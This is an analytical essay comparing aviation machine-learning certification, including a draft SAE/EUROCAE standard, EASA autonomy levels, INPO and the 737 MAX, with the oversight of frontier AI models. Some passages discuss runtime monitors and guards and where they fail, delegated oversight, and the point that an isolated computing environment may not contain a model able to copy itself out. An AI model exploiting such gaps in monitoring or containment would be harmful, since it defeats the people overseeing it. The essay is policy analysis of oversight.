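The draft aviation standard's scope limits show how far a general-purpose model is from anything the committee is ready to assure, though no frontier developer has proposed using the standard.

The committee's requirement of offline supervised learning already excludes current frontier models, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Their earlier training somewhat resembles supervised learning, since the model predicts the next token of a text and the text supplies the right answer. But nobody deploys a frontier model to continue existing documents word for word, so a low error on that task doesn't show that the model meets a requirement that matters for its use. A low error at finding runways does show this for a system deployed to find them.

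The requirement that the model stay frozen is easier to meet, because a company can fix the weights of a released model. But the model's behavior also depends on the conversation so far, any stored notes and the tools it can reach, which all still change. Ford describes a certified network as always giving the same output for the same input. A developer can come close to that with a language model by switching off random sampling, but this is of limited help if users rarely send the same input twice.

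The cap at level C is also hard to apply, because a general-purpose model has no single function whose failure an assessor could grade. If the assessor instead graded the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about, the level would be well above the cap.

The constituent must also be "defined and bounded", in the words of SAE International and EUROCAE. A company could draw that boundary around a model and its filters, but would have to redraw it whenever a customer connected the model to a new database or tool. Finally, the first issue of the standard omits information security and human factors. An aviation committee can postpone these for an altitude adviser that only trained pilots use. For a public chatbot, two of the main sources of danger are people who try to defeat the safeguards and people who trust the answers too much.

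### Bounding the application, the output or the autonomy

The obvious reply is to certify the application and leave the model uncertified. If an airline used a language model only to sort maintenance reports, engineers could state the domain, list the hazards and test on real reports. Bloomfield and Rushby already assign the first five steps to application developers, and ask which general claims about a foundation model would help those developers most. EASA seems to be moving toward this approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest concept paper, reports that EASA says it cannot currently certify artificial general intelligence but would consider ready-made language models under strict limits on criticality.

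This works as long as the application narrows what the model can do. A maintenance sorter that can return only one of twelve categories has a small set of possible failures, but a general assistant that the airline has only rebranded can fail in nearly all the ways the underlying model can.

Engineers can also pair a model they do not understand with a guard, or runtime monitor, a simple component that checks the model's behaviour in operation and intervenes when that behaviour leaves a safe region. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, where a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow are enough to keep the core safe without detailed knowledge of its interior. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation described the same approach to the panel that Evans covered: if the model fails, the aircraft detects the fault, alerts the pilot and falls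 back to a safe mode.

A guard is useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For an AI agent that pays invoices, a few lines of conventional code can block any payment above a set amount or to an unknown account. But deciding whether a chemistry answer would help somebody make a weapon takes much of the knowledge needed to write the answer. A developer will probably use another trained model for that check, and will then have to assure that model too. The guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but an agent halfway through moving a company's records may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

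Where no simple check exists, engineers can run two different models and compare their outputs. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) uses two dissimilar neural networks to raise an airport-sign reader from level D to level C. If each network missed one sign in 1,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same sign only once in a million. But if one network fails in a tenth of the cases where the other does, the joint rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Two networks trained without snow-covered signs might well both miss one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diversity makes systems more reliable, but say engineers cannot easily show by how much. The same doubt would apply to frontier models trained on much the same internet text.

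The remaining option is to limit what the system may do without a person. EASA grades aviation AI into four levels on this basis:

| AI level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI, which has no link to decisions |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
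| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level. An advisory system at AI level 1 could still need a high assurance level if a pilot who followed its bad advice might crash.

Until this year EASA's guidance stopped at level 2. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds level 3 and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge). At level 3 the human user may be somewhere else or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two ways of keeping control in such cases. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. That system is in effect a guard, and like other guards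 it is weak if nobody can write a simple test for trouble.

The paper is guidance issued for comment, not a rule. Ryan reports that EASA's first proposed regulations cover only AI that assists people or works with them. Even so, EASA's guidance has moved ahead of the draft standard on reinforcement learning.

Researchers have proposed similar scales for general AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, and an observer can do little except watch the agent and switch it off. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a company could give a very capable model little autonomy.

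Both ladders classify systems by who is in charge, but EASA's is easier to apply because a pilot's tasks are already well defined and regulators control who may perform them. A coding agent's user can start as a collaborator and become an observer the same day, after getting tired of approving each command. Neither ladder measures how bad a failure would be. Aviation uses the assurance level for that, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

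### Harm outside the certified application

Certifying an application does little to prevent misuse of the model behind it. An airline can prove that its maintenance sorter is safe while somebody else uses the same model, through another service, to plan a cyberattack. The model need not malfunction for this to happen, but aviation's hazard analysis mostly covers malfunctions and mistakes in systems that trained people operate, and leaves deliberate attack largely to security engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend joining the two kinds of analysis and defining the threats a system must withstand, but an application developer can do this only for its own product. Somebody still has to examine what the model could do for a hostile user anywhere, as frontier developers already do when they test for dangerous abilities. Limiting autonomy does not help much either, because a model that only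 answers questions can still give an attacker useful information.

A general-purpose model can also cause harm before it has any application. Aircraft makers fly prototypes before certification, but with restrictions on where they fly and who is on board, and a prototype cannot copy itself out of the test area. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the FAA regards experimental aircraft and cargo operations as lower-risk places to gain early experience with AI. A frontier company's nearest equivalent to these restricted settings is an isolated computing environment, which OpenAI no longer considers enough on its own.

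Companies also use new models internally, often for research and programming, where a model may have more freedom and better access to valuable systems than any customer would give it. A company could write an operational design domain for that work, with a list of permitted tools and a guard on each. It would have to do so before the first internal use, when it knows least about what the model can do.

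## The case for regulators and industry writing standards together

If a company writes a safety case or an operational design domain, somebody has to decide what the document must contain and whether it is good enough. In aviation, manufacturers and regulators largely settle the contents together, and regulators decide whether a product passes. Some researchers think frontier AI companies and regulators could at least settle the contents together in the same way.

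Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from industry safety initiatives, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that similar initiatives could apply AI companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks without overburdening the companies. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and two to national regulators, so they evidently don't expect industry to manage alone.

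### What makes competitors cooperate

The best-known voluntary body in nuclear power is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the head of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

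Utilities put up with this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, that the industry's mutual insurer now uses INPO's inspections to set premiums, and that federal regulators remain an important check. The paper suggests that frontier AI companies share a similar reputational risk.

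INPO is having more trouble recruiting newcomers. Nine companies are in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors, and Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join. An adviser to one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet know what oversight the regulator would create. Established utilities had running plants to lose, and a regulator already oversaw them. Frontier AI companies also have plenty to lose, but they don't yet have a regulator like that.

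*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt's 2020 report at the University of California, Berkeley, examines competition and safety in aviation. According to Gupta's (2020) summary, Hunt found a gentle race to the top on safety and little evidence that competition would overwhelm it. After a crash, the manufacturer faces fines, loses contracts and suffers damage to its reputation, and frightened passengers avoid rival aircraft too. Manufacturers therefore avoid competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines protested and Airbus withdrew it.

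Aviation companies are also unusually open about their mistakes. Gizmodo describes a reporting system that lets anyone working in US aviation submit a safety report anonymously and without punishment. Analysts search the reports for early signs of accidents.

Hunt also found that companies wanted rules. Hunt's 2020 Fortune article described Andy Taylor, who was trying to bring AI into air traffic control at the British provider NATS. Taylor's biggest obstacle was the lack of AI safety regulations, which left him with no requirements to design to. Manufacturers were reluctant to invest heavily in products that later rules might exclude. Hunt warned that without more resources and political leadership, writing the standards could take years or even decades.

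This last incentive is the hardest to reproduce in frontier AI. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval before it can sell, so it has a strong reason to help finish a standard that is holding up its product. An AI company can usually release a model without one, so it loses nothing if the standard is delayed, and the people exposed to the model bear the risk until the standard is finished.

### The committee's timetable

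Even with that incentive, the joint committee on machine learning has taken far longer than it planned. It formed in June 2019 and had more than 500 members by 2020, when its SAE chairman, Mark Roboff, said in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that he expected a means of compliance by autumn 2022. He thought that the technology for autonomous flight was robust and that certification was holding it back.

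| When the committee or its parent body gave the date | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Autumn 2022 |
| First half of 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The dates for 2025 and 2026 come from EUROCAE's web page for the committee and from the slides that SAE International and EUROCAE showed the FAA. If the committee meets its latest target, it will have taken seven and a half years instead of a little over three.

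The earlier documents were late too. EUROCAE says the committee's first report, the Statement of Concerns, was due within six months. According to the committee's slides, it came out on 30 April 2021, nearly two years after the committee formed, though EUROCAE's page dates it to the end of 2020. An agreed taxonomy followed on 12 December 2024.

SAE's first ballot on the standard closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's consultation opened that August for 45 days, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish worked use cases by mid-2026. Reports on those use cases and on reinforcement learning are now due on 30 June 2027.

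The 1,800 ballot comments are a poor measure of how deeply members disagreed, because a comment can be anything from a punctuation fix to a fundamental objection. The draft's scope is a better measure. In 2020 Roboff was writing about systems "up to and including autonomous flight", but the first issue covers only frozen models and goes no higher than level C. Members left out what they could not agree on, including levels A and B. That is a sensible way to finish a standard, but it means a consensus body will probably deal with the most dangerous uses last. A frontier AI committee that worked this way might begin with customer-service chatbots and postpone the models that worry people most.

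### How regulators take part and can still refuse

The FAA and EASA both take part in the committee, so they can raise objections while the text is being drafted. But the standards SAE and EUROCAE publish are not law. Each regulator decides afterwards whether to recognise a standard, and can decline even after helping to write it for years. The FAA usually recognises one through an advisory circular, and EASA through an "acceptable means of compliance". Both recognised DO-178C, the software guideline, in this way.

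Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both agencies have used this position to set out what they want. EASA has said that its recognition depends partly on whether the standard reflects a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and from experience in research and certification. The FAA has doubts about the draft's emphasis on process. Both agencies can influence the standard without winning a vote, because manufacturers have little use for a standard their regulator won't accept.

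The agencies have taken different routes in the meantime. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "standards-first". The agency published a roadmap in 2020, and then guidance on what it would expect, before it approved any machine-learning product. It then moved on to regulation, opening a consultation on 10 November 2025 on NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote the specifications in response to the requirements in the EU's AI Act, and intends them as a framework it can later extend to more areas of aviation.

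EASA's main worry about the draft standard was that it would come too late to support this work. Rather than wait, the agency issued its proposal with its own acceptable means of compliance and guidance, so it was writing methods as well as rules while the committee was still answering comments. The standard may still arrive in time, because EASA's process has not been quick either. Ryan reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal, applying the framework to individual areas of aviation, is still to come.

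The FAA started later, in about 2022, and works from individual applications. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, published a roadmap in 2024, and relies on issue papers for now. It plans to write broader standards after learning from these cases.

Regulators can use these case-by-case tools to approve a product before a standard is finished, so supporters of the aviation model can point to them when critics complain that consensus is slow. EASA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for product features that existing rules do not cover, and has used them for early AI applications from several manufacturers and suppliers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In the United States, the FAA's agreement with Collins on the altitude adviser applies under several of the agency's equipment standards.

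The interim route has produced evidence about what an applicant can show, but not yet much that a second applicant can reuse. A company with a runway detector, for instance, would have to negotiate from scratch. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will also have to do the work twice, once for each regulator, and that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They suggest joint pilot projects and published issue papers for common uses. The interim route works only because applicants cannot sell their products without the regulator's agreement. A frontier AI company that did not need such agreement could walk away from a negotiation that was going badly.

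### Incumbents as authors

Another objection is that established companies will write rules to suit themselves. The committee's leadership gives some grounds for suspicion. EUROCAE lists no regulator as chair, secretary or editor. The chairs come from Airbus and Thales, the secretary from the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, and the editor from AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative.

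The draft shuts manufacturers out of the applications with the most obvious commercial appeal, including autonomous flight, which a captured committee would be unlikely to do. Incumbents could still benefit less visibly. According to Gupta's summary of Hunt's report, certification is slow to pay off and hard on companies that are short of cash, while those that can afford it gain an advantage. A large manufacturer can also send engineers to meetings for seven years, while a small company may see the standard only when it is finished.

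AI companies have begun to draft their own rules. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would have required no licence for evaluators and let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In aviation, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that would override state laws.

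### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious objection concerns what happens after the rules are written. Boeing obtained the required FAA approval for the 737 MAX before selling it. Two of the planes then crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

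In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard analysis. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. Its engineers tested this assumption by making the nose drop in a simulator and watching how pilots responded. But they did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents faced all of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

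This matters for the draft standard's cap because a "major" rating on a large airliner leads to level C. If engineers made the same mistake about a machine-learning function, the cap would allow a function that could destroy an aircraft. Training the model more carefully would not correct the mistake, which would be in the hazard analysis.

The FAA could have caught Boeing's mistake, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the agency.

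The House of Representatives' transportation committee went further in its final report of September 2020. It found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. It also found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Congress tightened the rules on delegation that December.

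Some delegation is probably unavoidable, since no regulator can employ enough specialists to repeat a manufacturer's work. The failure came when the FAA no longer understood the system well enough to know which delegated decisions to question. That danger would be greater in frontier AI, where the companies hold most of the expertise and the technology changes faster. Having several regulators helps a little, because another country's agency can do its own review. But Bezzecchi and colleagues hope for a single approval accepted worldwide, which would save money partly by removing that second review.

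### Frontier AI's nearest equivalents

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a jointly written standard. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer can follow the code to show that it complies. Like DO-178C, the code is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to justify it. Independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies. The experts could move much faster than the aviation committee because they did not need participants to agree to each line.

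The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) also left more to be worked out later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is an entire report interpreting one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Companies must allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

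Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one. A company that has signed the code sends the Commission a safety report on its model and can release the model without waiting for a reply.

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies gives them a closer view of the companies' work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's four embedded assessors can also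 publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

These evaluators are better placed than Boeing's representatives were because they do not work for the company they are judging. But they lack the regulatory authority that Boeing's representatives exercised. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic could still release it.

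Some US states are considering certification by private bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut, where a state department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it from liability. The institute objects that, under current proposals, developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory insurance instead. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect properly, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. However, insurers may struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

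Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major legislative proposals from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Officials with that power would still have to find the danger and act in time. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is the central feature of aviation regulation. None of the three is law, so no frontier developer yet needs a regulator's approval under any of the arrangements described here.

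If Schiff's bill passed, the new regulator would have to start work without an agreed means of compliance. It would probably have to begin as the FAA did with Collins, by working out with each developer what evidence would count. The FAA could start with an altitude adviser, but the new agency's first applicant might be the most capable model in the world.
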